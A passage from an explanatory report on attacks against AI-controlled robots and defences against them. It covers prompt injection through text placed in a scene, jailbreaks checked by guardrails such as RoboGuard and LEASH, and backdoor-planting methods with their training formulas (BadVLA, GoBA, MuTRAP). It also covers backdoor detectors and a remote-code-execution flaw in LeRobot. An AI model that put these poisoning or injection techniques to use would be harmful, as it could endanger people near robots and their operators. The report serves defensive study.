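| Warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the model to compare the plan with the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Painting over all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

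Qwen's low starting rate may rise with a more conspicuous note, because the model's outputs mostly did not mention the notes and seldom rejected them explicitly. Painting over text gave complete protection in this test, and none of the defences reduced performance on the sorting task. However, a packing arm that has to read address labels could not use painting over text in this form.

Burbano and colleagues raise a similar objection for vehicles, since a self-driving car has to obey a road worker's handwritten sign. They also argue that accepting commands only from authenticated people works when the trusted group is small and known, but not on a public street. The packing table is closer to the first case, so its operator could accept commands only from logged-in staff and treat everything on a parcel as an address, not an instruction.

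The same rule should apply to sound and other sensor input. *RIPA* (2026) tested attacks that used text on objects, speech and false sensor readings against a simulated robot running ROS 2. The attacks succeeded in 67 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on which of five language models planned the robot's actions. Attackers may also want to keep a robot stopped, and *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes false but plausible warnings that do this.

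### RoboGuard: checking the plan against rules

Filtering a robot's words is not enough, because a model may refuse in words and still output the harmful plan. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) calls this failure safety misalignment. RoboGuard checks the plan itself. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues designed it partly in response to RoboPAIR and described it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). Before the robot starts, an engineer writes general rules and describes the robot's functions. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

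1. **Making the rules concrete.** A separate language model receives the rules and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the paths between them. It never receives the user's instruction, so a jailbreak in that instruction cannot reach it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes constraints for this particular scene in linear temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. If a person is standing in region 3, one constraint might be $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto(region 3)}$, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not".

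2. **Checking the plan.** RoboGuard joins the constraints into one specification, $\phi_{\text{safe}}=\phi^{(1)}\wedge\phi^{(2)}\wedge\dots\wedge\phi^{(n)}$, all of which must hold. It turns this into a small state machine and feeds in the planned actions one by one. If the machine finishes in an accepting state, the plan obeys every constraint and the robot can run it.

3. **Repairing the plan.** If the check fails, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the constraints. The aim is to follow the original plan as far as safety allows. The published algorithm has only two outcomes, though: it returns either the proposed plan or the safety specification in its place.

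Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ whatever the planner proposes, but not that $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ is the right specification. In their tests the failures came from the first step, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the model did not reason step by step at this stage, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

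In simulation, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans under RoboPAIR attacks from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent, over 210 runs. On a real Jackal robot, the rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, but the test used only 35 harmful requests, so the true rate could still be about 8 per cent. The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, though only ten were tested. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's constraints and the map while refining the request, 5.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. That is a fairly strong result, although each attack was limited to 15 model queries.

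Tests by other groups were less favourable:

| Test | Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | RoboPAIR | 92% | 2% |
| Yeke and colleagues, answers on still images | RoboPAIR | 17–81% | 15–53% |
| Yeke and colleagues, answers on still images | Harmful request in innocent wording | 29–99% | 29–99% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, simulated homes | Average of five attacks | 48% | 24% |

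Yeke and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the step that translates a request into function calls. Words such as "boiling" or "violently" can be lost in that step, and the formal check then detects no violation. The dangers tested also differ. RoboGuard's designers used a wheeled robot that mostly moves between places on a map, where rules about where it may go cover many of the dangers, whereas the simulated homes involved fire, electric shock and poisoning, which depend on what the robot does with an object.

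RoboGuard's other weak point is the map it relies on. When Ravichandran and colleagues told the Jackal to find and hit a person, RoboGuard at first allowed it to explore because the map contained nobody. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the collision. It would not add that constraint for a person the camera missed. An adversarial patch that hides people, or an intruder in the middleware who deletes them from the map, could defeat the check without tampering with the planner. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures and that preventing this requires separate protection for perception.

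### Newer defences and their costs

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared RoboGuard with five other guardrails on the same simulated household robot. The strongest was RoboSafe, which checks each action against executable safety conditions just before the robot performs it. It reduced harmful outcomes from 47.7 to 5.8 per cent, close to the 5.22 per cent that *RoboSafe* (2025) reports for one type of jailbreak. *RoboSafe* also describes the added time as negligible, but in the independent test tasks took 4.5 times as long, and the guardrail blocked 91 per cent of safe instructions.

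Lighter checks interfered less with the robot's work but stopped fewer attacks. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model trained to classify unsafe requests, reduced harm to 20 per cent when it screened only the text of the instruction. It blocked under 3 per cent of safe instructions and added almost no delay. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to each action, was about as fast but left harm at 36 per cent.

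When the guardrail Llama Guard checked plans using the camera image as well as the text, rather than the text alone, harmful outcomes rose from 21 to 34 per cent, while wrongly blocked safe instructions fell from 22 to 12 per cent. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenery in the images dilutes the warning signs in the text.

The most recent system, *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), takes the opposite approach and relies on the camera. It places three checks around the planner. One screens the instruction, one reviews each proposed action, and one examines steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring, just before they happen. A fast decision model scores each proposal for safety using current camera images, and anything at or below a set threshold fails. If an action fails, the planner must propose another, so the task can continue. *LEASH*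 uses a fast model because a general-purpose language model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports tests of LEASH on current planners, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. Without LEASH, the share of runs that caused or risked harm ranged from 9 to 77 per cent. In the simulated tasks, LEASH cut the rate from 11.2 per cent to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.2 to 12.7 per cent for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Safe completion rose for all four planners in that comparison, so the reduction in harm did not come from stopping every task.

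These figures are not attack success rates, because only 12 of the simulated tasks and 2 of the physical ones contain planted instructions, such as a note asking the robot to put a power bank in water. Many of the rest test whether a planner detects ordinary danger. In one run without LEASH, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. Limits on movement, which a later section covers, would not catch that error, because the path to the bowl can be smooth and free of collisions.

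LEASH's checks also receive the same scene as the planner, including any note in it. The second model call that Samarakoon and colleagues tested was exposed to such notes too, and those that still got past it on Gemini were mainly disguised as safety messages. RoboGuard's rule-writing model works from a map instead, so a note would reach it only if the mapping software copied the text into the map.

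## Robot models with hidden triggers

The patches and notes described so far misled models that no one had tampered with. An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, while the model is being trained or distributed, and later only has to present the trigger, which may be an object or a word.

### How training plants a backdoor

Ordinary training has one goal, which is to match the model's output to recorded examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains for a second goal at the same time:

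$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x\oplus\tau),\,a^{\dagger})\big]$$

- $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $x$ is what the robot senses and is told, and $a$ is the correct response.
- $\tau$ is the trigger, and $x\oplus\tau$ is the same situation with the trigger present.
- $a^{\dagger}$ is the response the attacker wants.
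- $L$ measures how far the output is from the desired response, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second goal.

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second links the trigger to the behaviour the attacker wants. The two goals barely conflict because one applies when the trigger is absent and the other when it is present.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attack language models that plan a robot's actions. They train with this formula directly, giving both goals equal weight. An attacker can get the same result without changing the training program. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (GoBA), Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) only add recordings to a public dataset. In these recordings, a person steers the arm through the attacker's task whenever the trigger object is on the table. When the victim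 trains on the mixture, their own program minimises the error on honest and malicious recordings together.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, split the work into two stages. The first changes how the model represents images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\big\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\|^2-\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i}\big\|f_\theta(T(x_i,\delta))-f_\theta(x_i)\big\|^2$$

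Here $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $T(x_i,\delta)$ is the input with the trigger $\delta$ added, and $\alpha$ balances the terms. The first term penalises any change on ordinary inputs. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes the internal values for triggered inputs away from the normal ones. During this stage, the similarity between the values with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

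In the second stage, the attacker freezes the vision part and trains the rest of the model on clean data. This data never produces the unusual values that the trigger causes, so the rest of the model does not learn to handle them. When the trigger appears, the arm starts along its normal path and then drifts until the grasp fails, which a bystander could mistake for an ordinary error. Both terms of the formula are necessary. Without the second, the attack success rate was about 1 per cent, and without the first, success on normal tasks fell from 97 to 74 per cent.

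### Why acceptance tests pass

A buyer's acceptance test compares the robot's success rate on normal tasks with the expected rate. The attacker's first training goal is to preserve that rate. In GoBA, the backdoored π0 averaged 95 per cent success on normal tasks and the clean π0 averaged 94 per cent. For OpenVLA, the figures were 80 per cent with the backdoor and 77 per cent without it. On BadVLA's long tasks, success without the trigger fell from 96.7 to 95.0 per cent, a difference of one run in sixty.

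The test can expose the backdoor only if the trigger appears. If it appears in a share $p$ of scenes, the chance that $n$ test runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For an object found on one parcel in a thousand, 500 test runs would miss it 61 per cent of the time. An attacker can choose an object not normally found in the warehouse and bring it in after testing, so that $p$ is zero during the test. Even if the trigger appears, the tester sees one failed pick among the arm's usual failures.

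A tester who types random words into a robot's instructions would quickly find a crudely made backdoor but probably miss one with optimised trigger words. Al Nahian and colleagues trained a planner to produce a harmful plan in response to ten trigger words taken from earlier research or chosen at random. Other words in the same position then set off the harmful plan up to 72 per cent of the time. When they chose the trigger words with an optimisation method, this happened at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

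### What each attack needs and achieves

| | BadVLA | GoBA | MuTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenVLA variants and SpatialVLA | OpenVLA and π0 | Seven openly available language models used as planners |
| What the attacker must control | The training process, with full access to the model | A small share of the training recordings | The training data or tuning of a small add-on to the planner |
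| Trigger | A block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick | A box with a toxic-material label | A rare or made-up word in the instruction |
| Effect of the trigger | Task success drops to between 0 and 5% | The arm completes the attacker's task in 97% of runs (π0) or 58% (OpenVLA) | 97–100% of the harmful steps appear in the plan |
| Normal task success, honest → backdoored | 97% → 96% (OpenVLA, pixel trigger) | 94% → 95% (π0), 77% → 80% (OpenVLA) | 37–69% → 45–71% (averages for five models) |
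| After further training | Backdoor survives | Not tested | Not tested |
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation | Simulation, and one demonstration on a real robot |

BadVLA needs the most access. In its scenario, a company pays an outside provider to train its model and cannot see what the provider does. The attacker only makes the robot fail, without choosing a particular movement. Image compression or added noise hardly reduced the average attack success rate, which stayed at 94 per cent or higher.

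Many buyers adapt a ready-made policy to their own tasks, so it matters whether this extra training removes the backdoor. Zhou, Tie and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model for one group of tasks and then trained it on another group. Across 12 combinations, the attack success rate ranged from 71 to 100 per cent. Their measure multiplies the damage done by the trigger by the model's normal success relative to a model without a backdoor, so the rate can fall even if the backdoor has not weakened. In the lowest-scoring case, the retrained model succeeded at its normal tasks only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the model without a backdoor. The published figures are consistent with the arm failing every run in which the trigger appeared.

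GoBA requires far less of an attacker, since anyone who publishes a dataset or helps to record one can carry it out without knowing which model will be trained on it. The LIBERO tasks have 50 clean recordings each, and the main experiments used 10 per cent malicious recordings, about five per task. In a separate test, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues reduced the share to 2 per cent, or one malicious recording per task. The arm completed the attacker's task in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent at 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, only half the tasks had a malicious recording, and the backdoor worked only on those.

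OpenVLA's lower rate of 58 per cent reflects poor execution more than resistance to the attack. In another 33 to 41 per cent of runs, it went for the labelled box but failed to pick it up or put it in the right place. The quality of the malicious recordings also seems to matter. For comparison, Zhou, Tie and colleagues tried simple data poisoning, pairing the trigger with random movements. The resulting model failed every task, even without the trigger. GoBA's recordings show a person completing a coherent task, which is probably why the model could learn it alongside its normal tasks.

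MuTRAP exploits a common way of adapting language models. Many robots send their requests to a large shared model on a central server. The robot's maker leaves that model unchanged and trains a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that the software places in front of each request. The backdoor is entirely in the soft prompt, so an inspection of the shared model would not find it. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told reporters that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use a third party with expertise in kitchens or warehouses (Patel, 2026, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*).

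MuTRAP's high attack success rates measure how many of the harmful steps appear in the written plan. A second score, between 99.4 and 100 per cent, shows that harmful steps almost never appear in plans made without the trigger. It does not measure whether those plans work, so Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator. Average success rose slightly for all five models tested, but results on individual tasks varied widely. With Llama-2, success fell from 97 to 62 per cent on a computer task and rose from 5 to 51 per cent on a television task. Differences that large between two training runs could hide a modest loss of quality.

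The real robot was an arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand on a table. After an instruction containing the trigger word, the planner produced a plan that ended with cutting the hand, and the robot carried it out. The researchers report no success rate for the real robot. The attacker also has to get the word into the robot's instructions. A warehouse that accepts commands only from logged-in staff would make that harder, but this would not stop GoBA, which needs only an object in the robot's view.

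Newer attacks are harder to notice or do not require interfering with training. *AttackVLA* (2025), which compares attacks on robot policies, found that all earlier backdoors in vision-language-action models relied on poisoned training data. *State Backdoor* (2026) still poisons the data, but its trigger is a particular state of the robot instead of an object that someone might notice. In *FlipVLA* (2026), the attacker flips selected bits in the trained model's weights so that the robot fails when a chosen object is visible. This requires detailed knowledge of the model and a way to write to its weights, but no access to training.

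### PROTEA's check of the plan

The group behind MuTRAP also developed a defence, which Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, describe. A separate language model acts as a judge and reviews the planner's output before the robot moves. It does not need to know the trigger, because it looks for harm in the plan:

1. Software removes objects that the plan does not involve from the description of the robot's surroundings.
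2. The judge receives the next action, the list of valid actions, the current surroundings and the actions it has already approved, and labels the action malicious or not.
3. If the action is malicious, the robot halts and the planner can try again. Otherwise a second call to a language model predicts how the action will change the surroundings, and the software stores the result for the next step.

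The stored history lets the judge connect steps that look harmless on their own. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is normal unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier.

To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues started with 750 ordinary household plans and inserted 91 kinds of hand-written harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the harder cases, they scattered the harmful steps among harmless ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the judge reads the whole plan once.

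| Judge | Harmful plans caught, one reading | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, one reading | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 92% | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% | 86% | 96% | 75% |
| Grok-3-mini | 96% | 95% | 93% | 69% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simpler check, and more of its alarms were false. The judges treated some steps, such as walking towards a bin, as suspicious in isolation, and labelled wasteful acts, such as discarding clean towels, as malicious.

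The paper reports the share of alarms that were correct, but not the false-alarm rate for harmless plans. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, PROTEA would have stopped between 22 and 43 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 3 to 10 per cent for a single reading. A packing arm could not work at either of PROTEA's rates unless someone reviewed the alarms.

PROTEA was more useful with weaker judges. Phi-4 and Mixtral caught only about half the harmful plans in a single reading, and Llama 3.3 caught 79 per cent. All three caught substantially more when they checked the plans step by step, including when the harmful steps were far apart. Every judge had the most trouble with plans that lose important items, such as when a robot throws away keys or a phone.

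Altaweel and colleagues did not test PROTEA on plans from a planner infected with MuTRAP, so its detection rate against that attack is unknown. PROTEA also depends on an accurate description of the surroundings and on a judge that the attacker has not altered. RoboGuard, the rule-based check described in the previous section, inspects plans in a similar way. Al Nahian and colleagues list it as a possible defence against MuTRAP but did not test it.

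Neither check can help when the backdoor is in the policy that moves the arm. The planner would still write "pick up the blue box", the judge would approve it, and the arm would reach for something else.

### Signatures, provenance records and protected start-up

A robot's maker can also use model signing to control which model reaches the robot. The publisher's software calculates a hash of the model's files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and signs it with a private key that only the publisher holds. The recipient recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes the result as a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. This record is useful because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it.

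*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing tool in April 2025. The tool handles models of any format and size, and OpenSSF has since made the tool's signature format a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The tool also accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create, so a robot's operator has to decide in advance whose signatures to trust.

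A provenance record describes how a model was made, including its datasets, software and earlier versions. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a standard for tracing media files to record the provenance of models, and covers poisoned data and models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, also aims to make records about models tamper-proof.

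Even together, the existing tools leave gaps. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signing a model's files does not verify where its training data came from. Two common formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can list a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic proof that the list is true. Encrypting a download protects the file only until it arrives.

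Secure boot (also called protected start-up) relies on a key, or the fingerprint of one, stored in a chip on the robot where ordinary software cannot change it. When the robot starts, code in the chip checks the first program before running it, that program checks the next, and so on. To protect the model, this chain must extend to the program that verifies the model's weights. If it stops at the operating system, an attacker can still replace the model.

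Suppose the warehouse arm receives a tampered policy in three different ways.

If an attacker on the network changes the file while the policy server downloads it, the server calculates a fingerprint that doesn't match the one the maker signed and refuses to load the file. The attacker could sign the altered file with another key, but this would work only if the server accepted signatures from anyone.

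In the second case, the maker itself publishes a poisoned model. A contractor who records training examples slips in one malicious recording per task, as in GoBA, and the maker trains the policy, tests it on normal tasks and signs it. The signature is valid because the file is exactly what the maker published. A provenance record would not reveal the poisoning either, since it lists the contractor's dataset like any other. Once someone discovers the malicious recordings, the maker can use the record to identify every model and robot that depends on them.

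An attacker who controls a robot arm's computer can swap the model's weights and edit the checking program so that it always reports a valid signature. The signature then no longer shows that the model is the original. If the check is part of a protected start-up chain, the robot detects the edited program at the next restart and does not run it, but until then the arm may keep working with the swapped model. A check that runs only at start-up would also miss an attacker who later flips bits in memory and leaves the stored file untouched. The maker can narrow this gap by repeating the check during operation from hardware that the attacker cannot alter. Later sections describe how attackers can gain such control through a policy server or a humanoid robot's radio link.

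### Tests that look for backdoors

Testing the model's behaviour is necessary only in the second case, where the publisher signs a poisoned model. None of the methods below can certify that a finished policy is free of backdoors, but some detect most of the published attacks.

The earliest chance to stop a hidden trigger is before training, by filtering out the malicious recordings. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues tried this on GoBA's recordings, using a clustering program to group them by where the arm ended up. When the attacker's task ended at a different spot from the normal one, the program found every malicious recording and rejected no clean ones. When both ended in the same place, it found none. Its accuracy in that case was still 82.5 per cent, but a filter that accepts everything would have scored the same, because most of the recordings were clean. A buyer who receives only the finished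 model cannot use this method.

A tester who has the finished model could try to find its trigger. Some methods reconstruct trigger words from language models, but Al Nahian and colleagues argue that these work less well when a model has many independent triggers. They did not test these methods against MuTRAP. Physical triggers are no easier to find. In GoBA, a model trained to respond to a biscuit packet mostly did not respond to the same packet at a different size, so a tester could try a close copy and still see normal behaviour.

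The most detailed results come from detectors that monitor the policy while it runs. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector trained on trusted runs without a trigger. Each time the policy chooses movements, the detector compares the numerical form of the inputs with its form in the trusted runs. It also predicts how those values should change between two neighbouring layers of the model and measures the error. It raises an alarm if either result exceeds a threshold.

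The researchers trained it on three long simulated tasks and tested it on the remaining tasks against the BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA attacks. In DropVLA, the gripper opens when a red dot appears in the image and the instruction contains a certain word.

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | 74% | 0% |

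TMT matched or beat all ten rival methods on detection. On a real arm with four tasks, it caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms. The results for GoBA would still cause problems in a warehouse, where an arm doing 1,000 picks a day would stop about 86 times because of false alarms. A run also counts as detected if an alarm occurs at any point, even after the arm has dropped what it was holding.

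TMT picks the layers for its second check only after the first check has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task, so the backdoor has to be triggered at least once before the detector is fully set up. The three attacks are older than the detector, so none was designed to evade it. The defender also needs access to the policy's internal values, which the maker has but a customer with a closed product usually does not.

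In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) look for a small area of the image that, when covered, returns the policy's internal uncertainty to its normal range. Covering that area can also restore the robot's normal behaviour without retraining. They report that the method lowers attack success on OpenVLA and π0.5, a successor to π0, while preserving normal performance. The method targets visual triggers, so it would have nothing to cover if the trigger were a state of the robot, as in *State Backdoor*.

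A maker that knows the trigger can remove the backdoor. *TMT* recorded pairs of scenes, one with the trigger and one without, and trained a copy of the backdoored policy to make the normal movements in both. Task success with the trigger present rose to between 92 and 96 per cent, while success without it changed by no more than 2.2 points. BadVLA's backdoor persisted through further training, which taught the model new tasks but did not correct its response to the trigger. If the maker suspects a backdoor but cannot find the trigger, retraining from data and a base model that it trusts is safer than adapting the suspect policy.

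## LeRobot: remote code execution in a policy server

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source library for recording robot demonstrations, training policies and running them on robots. Hugging Face lists support for hardware ranging from low-cost arms to the Unitree G1 humanoid, and for policies that include π0 and π0.5. In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck published a flaw in the part of LeRobot that connects a robot to its policy server. Anyone who could reach the server over a network could run their own programs on it without a password.

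### Why the policy runs on another computer

Robot policies keep growing, and a robot that waits for each result stands idle in the meantime, as Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) explains. LeRobot avoids the wait by splitting the work between two programs. A robot client runs next to the arm, and a policy server runs wherever there is a suitable graphics processor. The π0 policy alone takes up 14 GB of memory, according to the company's guide, *Asynchronous Inference*. The two programs work together as follows:

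1. The server starts without a model. When the client connects, it tells the server which model to load.
2. The client sends camera images, joint readings and the task.
3. The server returns a chunk of movements, 50 by default.
4. The client carries out the chunk while the server computes the next one. In the guide's example, the client sends new images once half the chunk is left, and it blends the movements where two chunks overlap.

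At 30 movements a second, a chunk of 50 lasts about 1.7 seconds, so the server has roughly 0.8 seconds to reply before the arm runs out of movements. *Async Inference*, documentation from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends this set-up for slow vision-language-action models.

### How a message could run a program

A program that sends data to another program first converts it into bytes, and the receiving program converts it back. LeRobot used pickle, the same Python format that attackers used for the malicious model files on Hugging Face's site. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions on the receiving computer. Python's manual therefore warns programmers to decode only pickles they trust.

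The server decoded both the client's set-up message and its camera images in this way. It checked that the set-up message contained the right kind of object only after decoding it, when any code in the message had already run. The security company SecureLayer7 traces this order of events through the code in *CVE-2026-25874*, its analysis of the flaw.

The server also could not tell whether a message came from the robot or from someone else. LeRobot sends its messages over gRPC, a widely used system that lets one program call functions in another. gRPC supports authentication and encryption, but developers have to turn them on, and LeRobot's developers had not.

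The robot client also decoded the server's replies with pickle, so an attacker who had taken over the server could run code on the robot's computer as well.

### From the server to the joints

Suppose the warehouse's packing arm uses LeRobot, and a contractor on the Wi-Fi takes over its policy server. Because the server chooses the arm's movements, the contractor could control the arm without a misleading label or hidden trigger. The client would blend the first false chunk of movements with the genuine ones left in its queue, but every later chunk would come entirely from the contractor. If someone disconnected the server, the arm could keep moving for more than a second while the client carried out the remaining movements. The emergency stop would halt it immediately.

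An attacker could also copy the camera images, the passwords stored on the server and the policy's weights without changing the robot's movements, or replace the weights with a backdoored version. After a break-in, the operator therefore needs to install a fix, restore the model from a trusted copy and change the stored passwords.

### The record from December 2025 to December 2026

Two researchers found the flaw independently, and more than three and a half months passed between the first report and the published CVE entry.

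- **December 2025:** A researcher using the name "chenpinji" reported the problem to the LeRobot team, according to The Hacker News (2026).
- **January 2026:** The team acknowledged the risk and replied that this part of the code "needs to be almost entirely refactored" because it had begun as an experiment.
- **February 2026:** VulnCheck reserved the number CVE-2026-25874 on 6 February. Its record, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), gives 27 February as the date the flaw became public.
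- **23 April 2026:** VulnCheck published the record and credited the discovery to its researcher Valentin Lobstein, who had confirmed the attack on version 0.4.3. The record covers every version up to 0.5.1.
- **24 April 2026:** CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added that a working demonstration existed and that attackers could automate the attack. It did not record any real attacks.
- **28 April 2026:** The Hacker News reported that no fix was available and that the team planned one for version 0.6.0.
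- **7 July 2026:** Hugging Face released version 0.6.0. Its announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions neither the flaw nor a fix.
- **5 November 2026:** Hugging Face released version 0.7.0, and its description of the package does not mention the flaw either.

SecureLayer7 identifies pull request 3048 as the fix but does not say which release contains it. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists nine affected releases from 0.3.2 to 0.5.1 in its entry *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), but the entry does not give a fixed release either. OSV last changed the entry on 16 July, after version 0.6.0 came out.

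At the start of December 2026, it was therefore still unclear whether 0.6.0 or 0.7.0 contained the fix. VulnCheck set 0.5.1 as the end of the affected range in April, before 0.6.0 existed, so that limit is not evidence that later versions are safe. An operator can check by searching the installed policy server and robot client for code that decodes pickles. Until then, it is safest to treat the newer versions as vulnerable. People who use LeRobot only to record data or train models do not run the vulnerable service.

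### Why the severity scores differ

VPN Central's *Hugging Face LeRobot flaw enables unauthenticated remote code execution* reports that VulnCheck scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 9.8. Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with little effort, without an account and without any action by a victim, and that the harm to the server's confidentiality, integrity and availability would be high. The scores differ because VulnCheck used CVSS 4.0 and NVD used CVSS 3.1, which convert the same judgments into different numbers.

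Neither score accounts for the robot. CVSS 4.0 has a separate rating for harm to systems connected to the vulnerable one, which VulnCheck set to "none". VulnCheck also left the optional human safety rating blank, and NVD treated the harm as confined to the server. These ratings are hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's own description, which says an attacker can also run code on the robot client. If VulnCheck had rated the harm to connected systems as high, the CVSS 4.0 score would have been 10.

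A warehouse should therefore not read the half-point difference as a disagreement about danger. It can rescore the flaw for its own site based on who can connect to the server and whether anyone works within the arm's reach.

### Repairs and what each one stops

| Repair | What it stops | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats that cannot run code | A message running a program on the server or the robot | Send false camera images or ask the server to load another model |
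| Authentication of both sides | Messages from strangers | Use a robot or server that they already control |
| Encryption | Reading or changing messages on the way | Attack the computer at either end |
| A server closed to the open network | Connections from outside | Connect from a device on the inside |
| Limits on the robot's movements | Fast or far-reaching movements | Put the box in the wrong crate, slowly |

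**Safer data formats** remove the flaw itself. The code change replaces pickle with JSON, a plain-text format for settings and labels, and safetensors, a format for large arrays of numbers such as images and movements. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that a safetensors file holds a short description of the arrays followed by the numbers, with nothing to execute. The receiver also checks a type label on each message.

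The protection comes from replacing pickle. SecureLayer7 claims that this type check would have stopped the attack on its own, but that seems wrong, because an attacker could put the correct label on a harmful pickle.

**Authentication** would have let the server reject the stranger before decoding anything. TLS, the encryption websites use, normally proves only the server's identity, so it would protect the robot from a fake server but would not stop a stranger from sending messages to the real one. In mutual TLS, the robot also has to present a certificate, so the server can refuse everyone else.

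Authentication still matters after the change of format because the client chooses which model the server loads. Without it, a stranger could request their own model and have it control the arm.

**Closing the server to the network** is the quickest measure while a fix is uncertain. In the guide's examples, the server accepts connections only from its own computer. This protects it from outsiders, but the client must run on the same computer or connect through an encrypted tunnel. SecureLayer7 notes that operators usually put the robot and server on the same private network and assume they can trust everything on it. A firewall rule that admits only the robot's address would block the contractor's laptop, unless the contractor can imitate that address.

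The operator can limit the damage further by running the server under an account with few rights. In SecureLayer7's demonstration, the attacker's command ran with full administrator rights inside the server's container, an isolated environment for running software.

**Movement limits** are the only measure in the table that still helps once the attacker controls the server. Caps like those on the *StairVLA* arm would apply to false movements as well as genuine ones. But if the robot client enforces them, an attacker who can run code on the robot's computer can switch them off. The motor controller, or another device that the client cannot reconfigure, should therefore enforce the limits.

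### Model files that run code

The policy server also loads model files, which a safe message format does not make safe. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, the software LeRobot runs on. For models that exist only as pickles, the security company Trail of Bits offers a scanner that compares the functions a file uses with a list of permitted ones. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the company still advises avoiding the format entirely.

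Storing weights in safetensors closes that route, but attackers have found others in the accompanying files. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, a crafted configuration file could run code when someone loaded the model, even with the setting that blocks outside code switched on. Users downloaded vulnerable versions an estimated 232 million times in six months, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*. The flaw worked only if the `kernels` package was also installed, and Transformers 5.3.0 fixed it. Trossen's instructions list Transformers as a requirement for running π0 through LeRobot, so a policy server could have had this weakness.

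Diffusers, the company's library for image and video models, had three related flaws. It downloaded a model in two steps and checked for outside code only in the first, so an attacker could deliver the code in the second. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports that version 0.38.0 fixed all three in May 2026. Signing, described in the previous section, would not reveal that such a file was harmful.

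### An ordinary flaw in an AI system

CVE-2026-25874 is not AI-specific in the sense used here, because a programmer can fix it without retraining a model. The same mistake would be just as dangerous in a payroll system. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes the flaw because it affects an AI system and could cause physical harm, according to the monitor's AI-written entry, *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026).

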